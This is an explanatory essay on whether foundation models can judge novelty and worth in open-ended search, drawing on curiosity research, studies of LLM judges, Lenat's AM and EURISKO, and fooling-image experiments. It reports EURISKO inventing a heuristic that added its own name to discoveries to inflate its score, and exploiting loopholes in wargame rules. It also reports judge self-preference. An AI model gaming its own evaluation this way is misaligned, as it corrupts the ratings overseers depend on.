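# Can foundation models judge what is interesting far from their training data?

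## What is a model judge of interestingness?

A model judge of interestingness is a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks) that a program uses to judge whether something is new and worth having. It may be a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The thing it judges, usually called an artifact, may be a task, an image, a program, a research idea or a paper. Programs now produce artifacts faster than people can look at them, and Gangloff (2026) observes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that once artifacts are easy to generate, the hard part is selecting among them.

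The need is greatest in open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things with no final goal. It is modelled on biological evolution and human culture, which have no final goal either. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) presented it as a grand challenge for computer science that few people had heard of.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that invents tasks for a simulated robot that can move forward and back, turn and jump. The program starts from a few seed tasks. It describes a new task in words, writes code for a simulated world, and trains the robot there by trial and error. If the robot succeeds, the task enters the archive, the growing store of artifacts that the search keeps and builds on. The program also stores failed tasks there, labelled as failures, so that later proposals can avoid them. In one run,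 the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the program then proposed a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross that too, starting from the skill it had learned on the moving bridge. The moving bridge was a stepping stone, an artifact whose value lies in what can later be built from it.

So far the program's only test for a task is whether the robot can learn it, and that test accepts too many tasks. Kicking a ball into a goal is a reasonable task. Kicking it in from slightly to the left is a different task, which the archive does not yet contain and the robot can learn, and there are endless variations like it. A program that accepts them all will keep adding tasks forever without making meaningful progress.

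The ball-kicking variants lack worth, which is the value of an artifact apart from its newness, including the value of whatever it later leads to. Novelty is difference from a particular set of existing things, so a task can be new to the archive but centuries old in the human record. Interestingness is novelty and worth together, as a person would judge them. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use the word in nearly this sense, for tasks that are worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and they add that nobody has managed to define these qualities well, let alone quantify them.

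### Hand-written measures and their failures

People did try. The oldest idea in this line that concerns an archive is to reward distance from what is already in it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the reasoning: the more ambitious a goal, the less anyone knows about the steps that lead to it, so a search may do better to collect different behaviours than to chase the goal. The researcher first decides how to describe a behaviour in numbers, for instance by the spot where the robot comes to rest. The novelty of a behaviour x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours,

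ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours on record. A high score means that x lies in a thinly visited region, and the search breeds from it.

This works where the environment allows only a small number of possible behaviours. Elsewhere, according to the same paper, novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". For example, if part of a maze's outer wall is removed, a robot scored by where it stops can walk out through the opening and stop at a new place far from the last one every time, without learning anything about getting through a maze. The choice of description also determines much of what counts as new. If the description of a ball-kicking task includes the ball's starting position, every trivial variant counts as new, but if it leaves the position out, the measure misses the cases where position matters.

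A different approach measures surprise. The agent carries a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. This draws the agent to places it has rarely visited, because they are hard to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this on 54 simulated environments with no other reward, and it did surprisingly well. In three quarters of the Atari games, the better of their two main versions collected more points than an agent acting at random. Their explanation is that people design games so that a player who looks for new things makes progress, which may not be true of an environment without a designer.

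An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on randomness. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict the motion pixel by pixel, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. The standard version of the problem replaces the leaves with a television that shows random channels. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning to reach the goal slowed drastically, though in long runs the agent sometimes got there. Even a perfect predictor would not help, because the expected reward would then equal the entropy of the next observation, which is how unpredictable it inherently is. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the reward confuses uncertainty that more data would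 remove with noise that no amount of data removes. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that, in a small grid world with both learnable and random cells, an early curiosity rule, apparently plain prediction error, ended with an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, compared with 2.35 for wandering at random.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed fix was to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error over time. Static on a screen never becomes more predictable, so it brings no reward. For a robot with a list of tasks, learning progress is simply the change in its recent success rate on a task. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the gap between a fast and a slow moving average of that rate, weighted towards tasks the agent still mostly fails. There is no gap for tasks that are already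 mastered or impossible.

Trivial tasks can still produce learning progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent guided by learning progress could rearrange silverware indefinitely, because it can get better at each new arrangement. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, by mixing 15 tasks that they counted as interesting with 90 dull repeats ("collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10) and 1,023 tasks that the agent could not do. The agent learned 4 tasks when trained on tasks drawn at random and 55 when guided by learning progress, but those 55 included only 9 of the 15 interesting ones. The experiment shows that learning progress misses a difference between tasks that any player of the game would notice. It doesn't establish what makes a task dull, because the researchers decided beforehand which tasks were dull.

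*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes interestingness as "a judgment of scientific potential" and notes that earlier programs for inventing mathematical concepts also relied on hard-coded measures of it. Gangloff compared several such measures with mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs whose contributors mark the main results of each file. One popular measure, proof length divided by statement length, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in about 69% of pairs. A weighted mixture of measures reached 78%.

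A partly accurate measure may be good enough to describe a collection but a poor target to optimize. This is Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues quote in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Asking a model instead

One solution is to ask a person. In 2012, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* combined the distance measure with interactive evolution, in which a human user picks what to breed from. But no person can keep picking throughout a search that is meant to run forever.

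Zhang and colleagues proposed using a foundation model to judge which tasks are interesting, so that nobody has to write a formula for interestingness. People recognise an interesting task when they see one, even if they cannot say what makes it so. They also write constantly about what interests or bores them, so a foundation model trained on that writing should have learned to make similar judgements. A program can get these judgements by describing the robot's skills to the model in plain words and asking which task would be interesting to learn next.

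The argument is attractive, but the failure of the formulas does not establish it, because a better formula might work. In computer-checked mathematics, one does. When Gangloff fitted the weights of the mixture to the selections recorded in Mathlib, it did as well as a language model that read both statement and proof, except on curated lists of famous theorems, where the language model did better. Using both together worked better than using either alone. The language model also did better on ordinary mathematics papers, which leave most of a proof's dependencies unstated. It ranked a result stated in the paper's introduction above another from the same paper in about 67% of pairs, against 63% for measures taken from the proof. A model judge is also more convenient because it needs only a prompt. The mixture needed a library with explicit proofs and thousands of recorded human choices to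 fit, and no such record exists for newly invented robot tasks.

### How to put the question, and where

A program can ask a model to judge interestingness in two ways. In pointwise judging, the model scores one artifact alone, as in Gangloff's study, where it rated how significant working mathematicians would find a given theorem. In pairwise judging, the model sees two artifacts and chooses the better one. Judging 200 tasks pointwise takes 200 questions, while comparing every pair takes 19,900. Pointwise judging also gives the program a score to compare with a threshold. A pairwise judgment only establishes which of two tasks is better, not whether either deserves a place in the archive.

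A score given in isolation, however, is poor at telling similar things apart. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random pick. Gangloff recommends comparing close variants with each other. The ball-kicking tasks are close variants, so a program that encounters them has reason to use comparisons, or at least to show the judge the nearest tasks in the archive along with the new one.

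The judge can also be used at different points in the search, and Faldor and colleagues use it at all three of the main ones. To generate a proposal, the program shows a model some archived tasks and asks for an interesting next one. To filter proposals, the program shows a model each finished proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards the proposal if the model judges it uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for filtering a model's own proposals: the whole archive does not fit into the prompt that produces a proposal, and models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one. Finally, to measure the run, researchers ask a model which of the tasks created and solved were interesting given what came before, and count them.

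The effect of an error depends on whether the model is proposing tasks, filtering them or measuring the results. A model that proposes tasks limits the search to what it can come up with. A filter that wrongly accepts a task wastes some training time and clutters the archive, which then shapes later proposals. Wrongly rejecting a task removes a possible stepping stone and everything that might have grown from it, and leaves no trace that anything is missing. Errors in measurement don't affect the search, but they mislead people reading the results. These errors are most worrying when the same model, or one trained on much the same text, also did the proposing and filtering, because a blind spot they share will look like success. Self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own output or text resembling it, also makes results look better than they are.

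### Taste from old work, applied to new

All of this depends on a taste learned from existing human work, but an open-ended search is designed to move away from that work. Within Mathlib, the judge that read the proofs as well as the statements beat the mixture of measures only on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks, and new territory has no such canon. The judge did far worse on definitions, which are about the closest thing in mathematics to stepping stones because mathematicians value them for what they make possible later. It ranked a main definition above an ordinary one in only 55% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Counting how often later work used the definition gave 68%, but a program can't use that count when deciding what to keep, because the later work doesn't exist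 yet.

On the other side, the judge did slightly better on 1,418 mathematics papers posted after its release than on older ones, so it cannot simply have been recalling which results became known. But these were still ordinary papers, written by humans in established fields for other mathematicians. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge shown a growing archive of discoveries "could generalize well outside the distribution of human data", but leave this for future study. Zhang and colleagues are more wary about a related problem. Citing Goodhart's law, they expect any judge, including their own, to develop pathologies once a search optimises against it. As a successful run continues, it builds new tasks on earlier ones that no person devised, and there is less and less human writing about anything like them.

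## What would make a judgment valid far from the training data?

An artifact can be far from a judge's training data in four ways. It may have appeared after the date at which the judge's training data ends. A model may have made it rather than a person. It may come in an unfamiliar medium, such as the code of a simulated world. Or it may rest on concepts that nobody has yet explained in writing.

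An artifact can be far from the training data in one way and near it in others. The mathematics papers in Gangloff's study were recent but otherwise ordinary. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, is nearly the opposite case. The game is centuries old, but *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaGo makes moves professionals would hardly ever make, and beats the best players with them. A judge's success on recent papers is little evidence of how it would rate such a move.

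Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of cases a model was trained or tested on and the kind it later meets. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies the shift that occurs when a judge assesses output from models that are stronger or weaker than the ones it learned from. An open-ended search that improves its own generator would cause this shift within a single run.

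### How to measure the distance

Dates settle whether a work is late. For unfamiliar media and concepts researchers need some other measure, and the common ones come from a model. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or an image, such that things the model treats as similar get similar lists. A common distance between two artifacts with embeddings a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

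which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Averaging d over an artifact's nearest neighbours in the archive gives the novelty-search formula again, with a learned description of each artifact in place of a hand-written one.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of n words the probability pᵢ, having seen the words before it, then

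perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p₁ + … + log pₙ]).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words.

Both measures are limited by the model that computes them. If two simulated creatures differ in a way the model did not learn to detect from its training data, their embeddings will be nearly identical and the measure will count them as duplicates. Perplexity depends on wording as much as on content, so a string of random letters scores very high, while a radical idea in ordinary English may score low. Human intuition about distance is not a safe substitute. *On the Shelf Life* notes that early computer vision studies found significant drops in accuracy after minor changes to the input.

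The errors also tend to occur on artifacts the judge is likely to get wrong. An artifact that is far from the training data in a direction the model doesn't represent will look close, and a judge based on the same model or a similar one is especially likely to misjudge it.

Artifacts that can run offer a partial solution, because a program can compare what they do. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that invented concepts and rules of thumb in several fields. Its "new" concepts were often equivalent to ones it already had, so it compared the parts that define a concept. Where these were procedures, it could run both on test inputs to see whether the answers matched. Lenat claimed only that the method worked well enough in practice, not that it solved the general problem. The method needs no model of similarity, but someone still has to choose the test inputs.

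### Three standards of validity

A judge might fail far from its training data, but whether it has failed depends on the standard of validity, and at least three are in use. A judgment can be valid because informed people agree with it, because it correctly compares the artifact with the existing record, or because it predicts what later proves fruitful.

Tests of judges mostly use agreement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, measures the validity of judgments by accuracy, by rank correlation and by Cohen's kappa, all of which compare the judge's answers with labels that somebody has supplied. Kappa corrects for luck:

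κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. Some models moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so the best judge on one kind of material may not be the best on another. A judge that gives the same answer every time may still be severely biased towards the option in a particular position.

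One of EURISKO's inventions shows how the three standards can lead to different judgments. In 1981 Lenat entered the program in a national tournament of a science-fiction wargame. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had modelled it mathematically and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most players brought similar fleets. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles.

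Most experienced players jeered at EURISKO's fleet, so a judge that called it worthless would have agreed with informed people. Calling it new would have been correct, since the fleets on record were mostly made up of huge ships. The fleet then won the tournament, which suggests that the players were wrong, though Lenat writes that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules and perhaps little that applied to real ships. For example, the rules cut a crew to the next lower power of ten when it was hit, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

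Even fruitfulness can be judged in more than one way here. The organisers changed the rules, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal. But it could still use a general rule it had extracted from its simulated battles, which was to choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme solution. With this rule it quickly designed a ship that had a key role in its 1982 fleet, which also won. The 1981 fleet was a poor guide to naval design but a good stepping stone to the 1982 fleet, and a judge asked only whether it was "interesting" would have had to give a single answer covering both.

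The jeering players were experts, but the fleet was unfamiliar to them too. When no person has the relevant experience, it is hard to know what to compare a judge with. One possibility is people who have had time to examine the artifact and some way to test it. EURISKO's second opponent presumably knew no more about such fleets than the others when he sat down, but he did some calculations, worked out what this one would do, and resigned without firing a shot. A panel that rates unfamiliar artifacts at first sight is a much weaker reference.

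An experiment or a simulation can also test a judgment. Lenat lists this among the conditions for automated discovery, and considers asking a human expert never quite as good. But a program that relies on a simulator cannot go beyond what went into it. Lenat writes that a program given a simulator built on Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's. A simulator also has loopholes, as the crew of 101 shows.

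Later use is the closest measure of a task's worth. It comes too late to guide the search, but it can help validate the judge after a run has finished. Researchers can count how many later tasks descended from each early one and compare the counts with the judge's early verdicts. But a rejected task has no descendants, so researchers cannot use the count to find tasks the judge wrongly rejected. And if the same judge admitted the descendants, the count partly measures the judge's agreement with itself.

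### Novel and learnable, but for whom?

Hughes and colleagues make the point of view part of the definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer watches. Having seen the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. The system is novel for this observer if, for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with

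E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E is the average over chance. Something harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

The television from the experiments on curiosity does not meet the definition. A screen of steady static is learnable at first, but it fails the test of novelty because nothing less predictable appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the surprises continue, but the set fails the test of learnability because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

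The observer's choice of which errors to count determines what is interesting. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers ignores the font and attends to the methods, so only errors about the methods count. The observer has to fix this choice without knowing the system. Otherwise, it could discard the system's artifacts, invent some of its own, and find those novel and learnable.

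Whether a system's output is both new and learnable depends on the observer. Aircraft designs are new to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them easily and find nothing new. Similarly, an average Go player can at some point no longer learn from a superhuman program's style, while someone who knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised by it.

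Suppose the observer is a fixed model, one that no longer changes with experience. If it sees each artifact alone, its prediction of artifact T doesn't depend on earlier artifacts, so ℓ(t′, T) = ℓ(t, T). Learnability requires this error to fall, so no system is open-ended for this observer.

Putting the archive in the prompt restores some learning, since a model can use the examples there to predict the next one. The length of the prompt and the model's ability to use it then limit how much it can learn. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar limit for a person who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Once memory is full, the reader starts to forget, and an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow without remembering what a derivative is. Retrieving only the most similar artifacts eases the limit, but the model still has to learn whatever an unfamiliar artifact requires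 from a handful of examples. If its error stays high, it has no good way to tell whether the artifact is noise or just too hard for it to learn, whereas a person could spend a year studying the artifact.

Hughes and colleagues propose using a model as a proxy observer inside the system, steering it towards what the true, external observer would find novel and learnable. The external observer, which for most purposes is people, remains the final authority. Once that observer is fixed, researchers can measure open-endedness, for instance by testing how well people predict what the system will produce next. The model's judgments are valid to the extent that they match the external observer's, and a definition of open-endedness can't guarantee that they will. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the system's output will be worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues warn that a search over all of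 mathematics or all proteins may get stuck producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. An observer whose error measure ignores usefulness might find these novel and learnable indefinitely.

### Why the original validation keeps looking good

Suppose that a judge agrees with people about 90% of familiar artifacts and 55% of unfamiliar ones. The numbers are invented. If u is the unfamiliar share of the archive, overall agreement is

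0.90 · (1 − u) + 0.55 · u = 0.90 − 0.35u.

Researchers validate the judge at the start, when 5% of the archive is unfamiliar, and then let the search run. The kappa values in the table are based on the assumption that people and the judge each approve half of the familiar artifacts and half of the unfamiliar ones, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance.

| Unfamiliar share of the archive | Agreement with people | Kappa |
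|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 76% | 0.52 |
| 60% | 69% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 62% | 0.24 |

The judge is the same throughout. If the researchers become suspicious and repeat the validation on the original artifacts, they get 88% again.

A closer look at the original data would hardly have helped to reveal the weakness. In a validation set of 400 artifacts, about 20 would be unfamiliar, and the judge would agree with people on about 11 of them. With so few cases, that number could easily have been 8 or 14 by chance. A judge that was equally good on familiar and unfamiliar artifacts would have scored about 360 out of 400 instead of 353, a difference that chance can also produce. To find the weakness, the researchers would have to collect unfamiliar artifacts on purpose or keep drawing fresh samples as the archive grows. The table shows a mild case, because it assumes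 that the search doesn't drift towards artifacts the judge wrongly likes.

Statistical corrections for a judge's errors can also fail when the data changes. Researchers typically estimate the errors on a human-labeled calibration set and use the estimate to adjust results elsewhere. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines which corrections still work when the calibration set differs from the data being judged. Suppose a judge approves 90% of interesting tasks and 10% of dull ones. If half of all tasks are interesting, then 90% of the approved ones are. If the search later yields only one interesting task in ten, that share falls to 50%, although the judge's error rates have not changed. A correction that still assumes 90% of approved tasks are interesting will therefore be wrong.

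A correction that reuses the two error rates can still work after this change if the rates stay the same. That assumption is reasonable when the same judge, with the same prompt, evaluates the same kinds of task in different proportions, but not when the artifacts are unfamiliar, because the error rates may then be different.

### The case for generalisation

The 55% agreement on unfamiliar artifacts was an assumption. Faldor and colleagues hope for much better agreement, and a serious argument with three premises supports that hope.

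One condition is that the prompt contains the archive of earlier tasks. A judge that can read those tasks can detect that a new one differs from them, even if its training data contained nothing like them. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot by itself be open-ended for an observer who can model that data, but that this no longer holds when material is added in the prompt, because the model can recombine it, given some external measure of validity.

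The premise is strongest for novelty relative to the archive. It is weaker for worth, because the archive records what the search kept, not what each item will be useful for. If an embedding selects which archived tasks go in the prompt and misses a near-duplicate, the judge compares the new task with the wrong ones.

Another premise is that judging is easier than making, which was one of Faldor and colleagues' reasons for filtering a model's own proposals. Plenty of people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. In those cases the quality is visible in the finished work, but a stepping stone can be easier to make than to judge. In one of EURISKO's simulated battles, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and nothing could hit it, round after round. The program had produced the design by accident, and it took a battle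 to discover that it was useful. From then on EURISKO deliberately included such a ship. A judge reading the list of ships before the battle would probably have missed the lifeboat's usefulness.

The remaining premise is that human writing records many encounters with the new, such as first reactions to unfamiliar music, reviews of strange theories, and arguments about whether an invention would ever be useful. A model trained on all this may have learned how people recognise promise in unfamiliar things, and not only which familiar things they like. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), which predates such models, offers some support. Lenat describes heuristics, or rules of thumb, as "compiled hindsight", and found that they often carry over by analogy, even between fields that seem to have little in common. He attributes this to a certain continuity in the world, so that what worked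 in one situation tends to work in similar ones.

The same paper contains two objections. First, a rule of thumb is only as good as the judgment that the new situation resembles the old one, and that judgment is in doubt when an artifact is unfamiliar. Second, Lenat reports that experts first asked for their informal rules usually deny having any or supply a small fraction, and that these rules almost never appear in journals or textbooks. Hughes and colleagues likewise write that the development of ideas and inventions is seldom recorded neatly. The second objection is somewhat weaker now because there is far more informal writing to learn from than there was in 1982. But people write much of the commentary on a breakthrough after they know how it turned out, and first reactions can be wrong, as when players jeered at EURISKO's fleet.

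The most serious objection, whichever premise one relies on, is that a judge may confuse what is new with what is merely new to the judge. Its main evidence of novelty is that it cannot match the artifact to anything it has seen. An obscure result from fifty years ago, anything published after the training cutoff, and nonsense all produce the same evidence. The judge can also make the opposite mistake and match a new idea to an old one because it is expressed in familiar words.

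A judge with access to the whole archive could in principle avoid mistaking old work in the archive for new work. The human record is different, because "nobody has done this before" is a claim about everything that anyone has done. Comparing the judge's ratings with people's may not expose the mistake, since the raters may not know the older work either. A more revealing test would mix old but little-known work with new work and check whether the judge can tell them apart.

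### An early precedent: AM and EURISKO

Hand-written rules of taste had these problems long before foundation models existed. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) described a program that developed new mathematical concepts, guided by a large body of heuristics. Some heuristics suggested what to try. Others rated the discoveries for utility and "interestingness", and the program added the discoveries to its vocabulary of concepts (Lenat and Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*).

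*The Nature of Heuristics* gives two examples of rules that lead to useful concepts. The first is to take an operation that combines two things of the same kind and use the same thing for both inputs, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. The second is to look at whatever produces an extreme result. For example, having very few divisors is extreme, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

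AM started from simple set theory, where a large fraction of its changes to old concepts produced useful new ones. It went on to discover arithmetic, though Lenat warns against making much of that, because AM already had a natural way to represent the numbers involved. Its success rate fell as it moved further from its starting point. Lenat at first blamed a lack of suitable heuristics, since AM couldn't discover powerful rules of its own for working in the new fields it had uncovered.

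He later gave a different explanation. AM stored each concept as a short program in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes rarely produced anything meaningful.

If the second explanation is right, the problem was mainly what AM proposed, and its rules for rating interestingness may have kept working while fewer and fewer proposals deserved a high rating. Lenat's 1983 account does not separate the two explanations, so AM is weaker evidence than it first appears that taste, whether learned or written by hand, becomes less reliable far from what it was based on. Lenat also considered a possibility closer to the question here, that the heuristics only encoded known mathematics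 and seemed sensible because the same mathematics had shaped everyone's intuition. He strongly believed that this was not so, and regarded EURISKO as a good test.

EURISKO could revise its heuristics and invent new ones. It began with AM's starting material and 50 heuristics that covered most of AM's 243. Once it had about 200 mathematical concepts, it considered another thousand in about 500 hours and judged 200 of them interesting. People later inspected those 200 and agreed. Their agreement covers only concepts that the program approved, in mathematics close to its starting material. Lenat doesn't say whether anyone checked the other 800 for mistakes. He found it sad that EURISKO had devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

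In more distant fields, the standards came largely from outside the program. In the wargame, a design's worth depended on how it did in simulated battles. Lenat also went through the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory. In three-dimensional chip design, the criteria for interestingness were specific to the field, such as computing a known function with fewer components or less power. An engineering professor also redirected the search when he decided it was working at too low a level of detail.

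EURISKO's ratings went wrong in their own way when it began to invent heuristics. One of the first heuristics it invented soon had nearly the highest possible score for worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of behavior so hard to prevent that he finally put part of the program's code where the rest could not change it.

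Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in fields people have hardly explored, provided the program can run experiments there. He admitted the argument is circular, because he drew these conditions from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. He thought EURISKO had even benefited in the wargame from its lack of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. A foundation model trained on what wargame players write would have had many such preconceptions.

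## What happens when models judge evolved images and simulated life?

A machine's judgment is easier to check on pictures than on wargame fleets, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a starfish. The oldest experiment of this kind predates today's foundation models. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search to breed pictures that raised the confidence of an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels. Their main classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

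The search kept one champion picture for each label. At every step it took a picture at random, changed it slightly and ran the result through the classifier. If the classifier gave the new picture a higher confidence for some label than it had given that label's champion, the new picture replaced the champion.

Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. One was a list of pixels that started as random noise. The other was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Each part of a CPPN affects many pixels, so CPPNs tend to draw regular shapes. For instance, passing the horizontal position through a bell-shaped function makes the left half mirror the right.

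After 5,000 generations, the CPPN pictures reached a median confidence of 88%, about what the classifier gives natural photographs, and many scored above 99.99%. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but they judged that a person who didn't know the intended label would not have guessed it. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. A picture only needs the features that separate its label from the other 999. Repeating a feature also helped a little, since the confidence often dropped slightly when the researchers removed some of the copies.

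Such pictures are adversarial artifacts, meaning that a model labels or rates them confidently although people see nothing in them that matches. Evolving pictures as lists of pixels produced fewer of them, and the model's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations. But for 45 labels, the model was more than 99% confident in pictures that look like television static.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier can assign labels confidently even far from its training data. A classifier estimates p(label | picture), the probability of each label given the picture, by dividing up the whole space of possible pictures, including vast regions that contain no photographs. A picture deep inside the "starfish" region gets high confidence even if it is nowhere near any photograph of a starfish. A model that also estimated p(picture), the probability of meeting such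 a picture at all, could lower its confidence in strange cases, but in 2014 no such model could handle large photographs. In an open-ended search, this correction would also count against good pictures of a new kind, because they are improbable too.

Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of the fooling pictures to the training set under a new label and trained a second classifier. It was much harder to fool with evolved pictures, and the median confidence was 12%, down from 88% for the first classifier. But when the researchers gave it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on a website called Picbreeder, it put 45 of them under the new label. Nguyen and colleagues count those answers as correct, since the pictures did come from CPPNs. However, the classifier had learned to detect that a picture came from a CPPN, so a search that used it as a judge would have thrown out most of the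 good pictures along with the bad. With a smaller classifier for handwritten digits, retraining didn't help, even after 15 rounds.

Using more than one classifier did not solve the problem either. When the researchers bred pictures for AlexNet or for a classifier with a different design, the other classifier gave about a fifth of them the same label. When they bred pictures for the average confidence of three different classifiers, that average still passed 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

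The same team built a creative tool from the same components and called it the Innovation Engine. According to *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018), it files each picture under the label the classifier predicts and uses the classifier's confidence to measure quality. This is essentially the setup that produced the fooling pictures, but it also produced pictures that look like strawberries, televisions and donuts. Some pictures from the fooling experiment, including a bagel, a computer keyboard and a chain-link fence, also resembled their labels, at least to someone who knew the label. The researchers entered some of their pictures in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

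The same kind of search, using the same kind of classifier as judge, produced both museum pieces and nonsense. The classifier's confidence was high for both, and a person had to tell them apart.

### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, where the 70 good pictures came from, ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor picked their favorites from a set of CPPN pictures, and the site bred the next set from those. Visitors could publish their results for others to evolve further. This dealt with the fatigue that limits interactive evolution, because nobody had to steer the whole search alone. The site has become the standard example of an open-ended search driven by people. Later researchers used pictures from the site as fixed targets and tried to evolve them again by rewarding resemblance, but failed.

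Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models. Their CPPNs take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and return its hue, saturation and brightness. The networks start simple, and mutations add nodes and connections.

A session begins with a sample of 100 pictures from the archive, 20 each of the top-rated, the best-rated recent, the most often continued, the latest, and random ones. The model either continues from one of them, which Earle and colleagues call branching, or starts from random networks. It then sees 15 pictures and selects one or more as parents. The program breeds 15 more, always including exact copies of the parents, and the model selects again. It can also switch colour on or off and change the strength of the mutations. At the 20th generation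 it must publish one picture and give it a title.

After every five publications, a copy of the model with no memory of any session rates a sample of the archived pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. Later sessions are likely to start from the top-rated pictures.

The default model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. Each run had 2,000 sessions that produced one picture each, and the researchers repeated each setting with six random seeds. They compared the results with 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site, including each picture's full ancestry.

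### What the researchers measured

*Semantic recall* measures how many familiar objects an archive contains. The researchers took 1,824 names of common objects and computed embeddings of the names and the pictures with a model that puts both in the same space. If s(i, c) is the similarity between picture i and name c, then

recall = (1/1,824) · [maxᵢ s(i, c₁) + … + maxᵢ s(i, c₁₈₂₄)].

Each name's score comes from its best match in the archive. The paper's text describes a sum of distances, which would be low for a good archive. But higher values are better in its results, so it presumably reports an average similarity instead.

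*Visual coverage* measures how spread out the pictures are. A program picks 100 representatives, starting with a random picture and then repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already picked. The score is the smallest radius at which equal-sized spheres around the representatives contain every picture in the embedding space. A radius of r means that the archive holds at least 101 pictures at least r apart from one another. The score is little guide to how varied the other 1,899 are, and they could be copies.

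*Semantic coverage* uses the same radius, but computes it from captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each picture in one sentence, and a text model embeds the sentences. By default, the model that writes the captions also chose the pictures.

*Tree balance* describes the family tree of the published pictures. A low value suggests that sessions keep continuing from the same few favourites.

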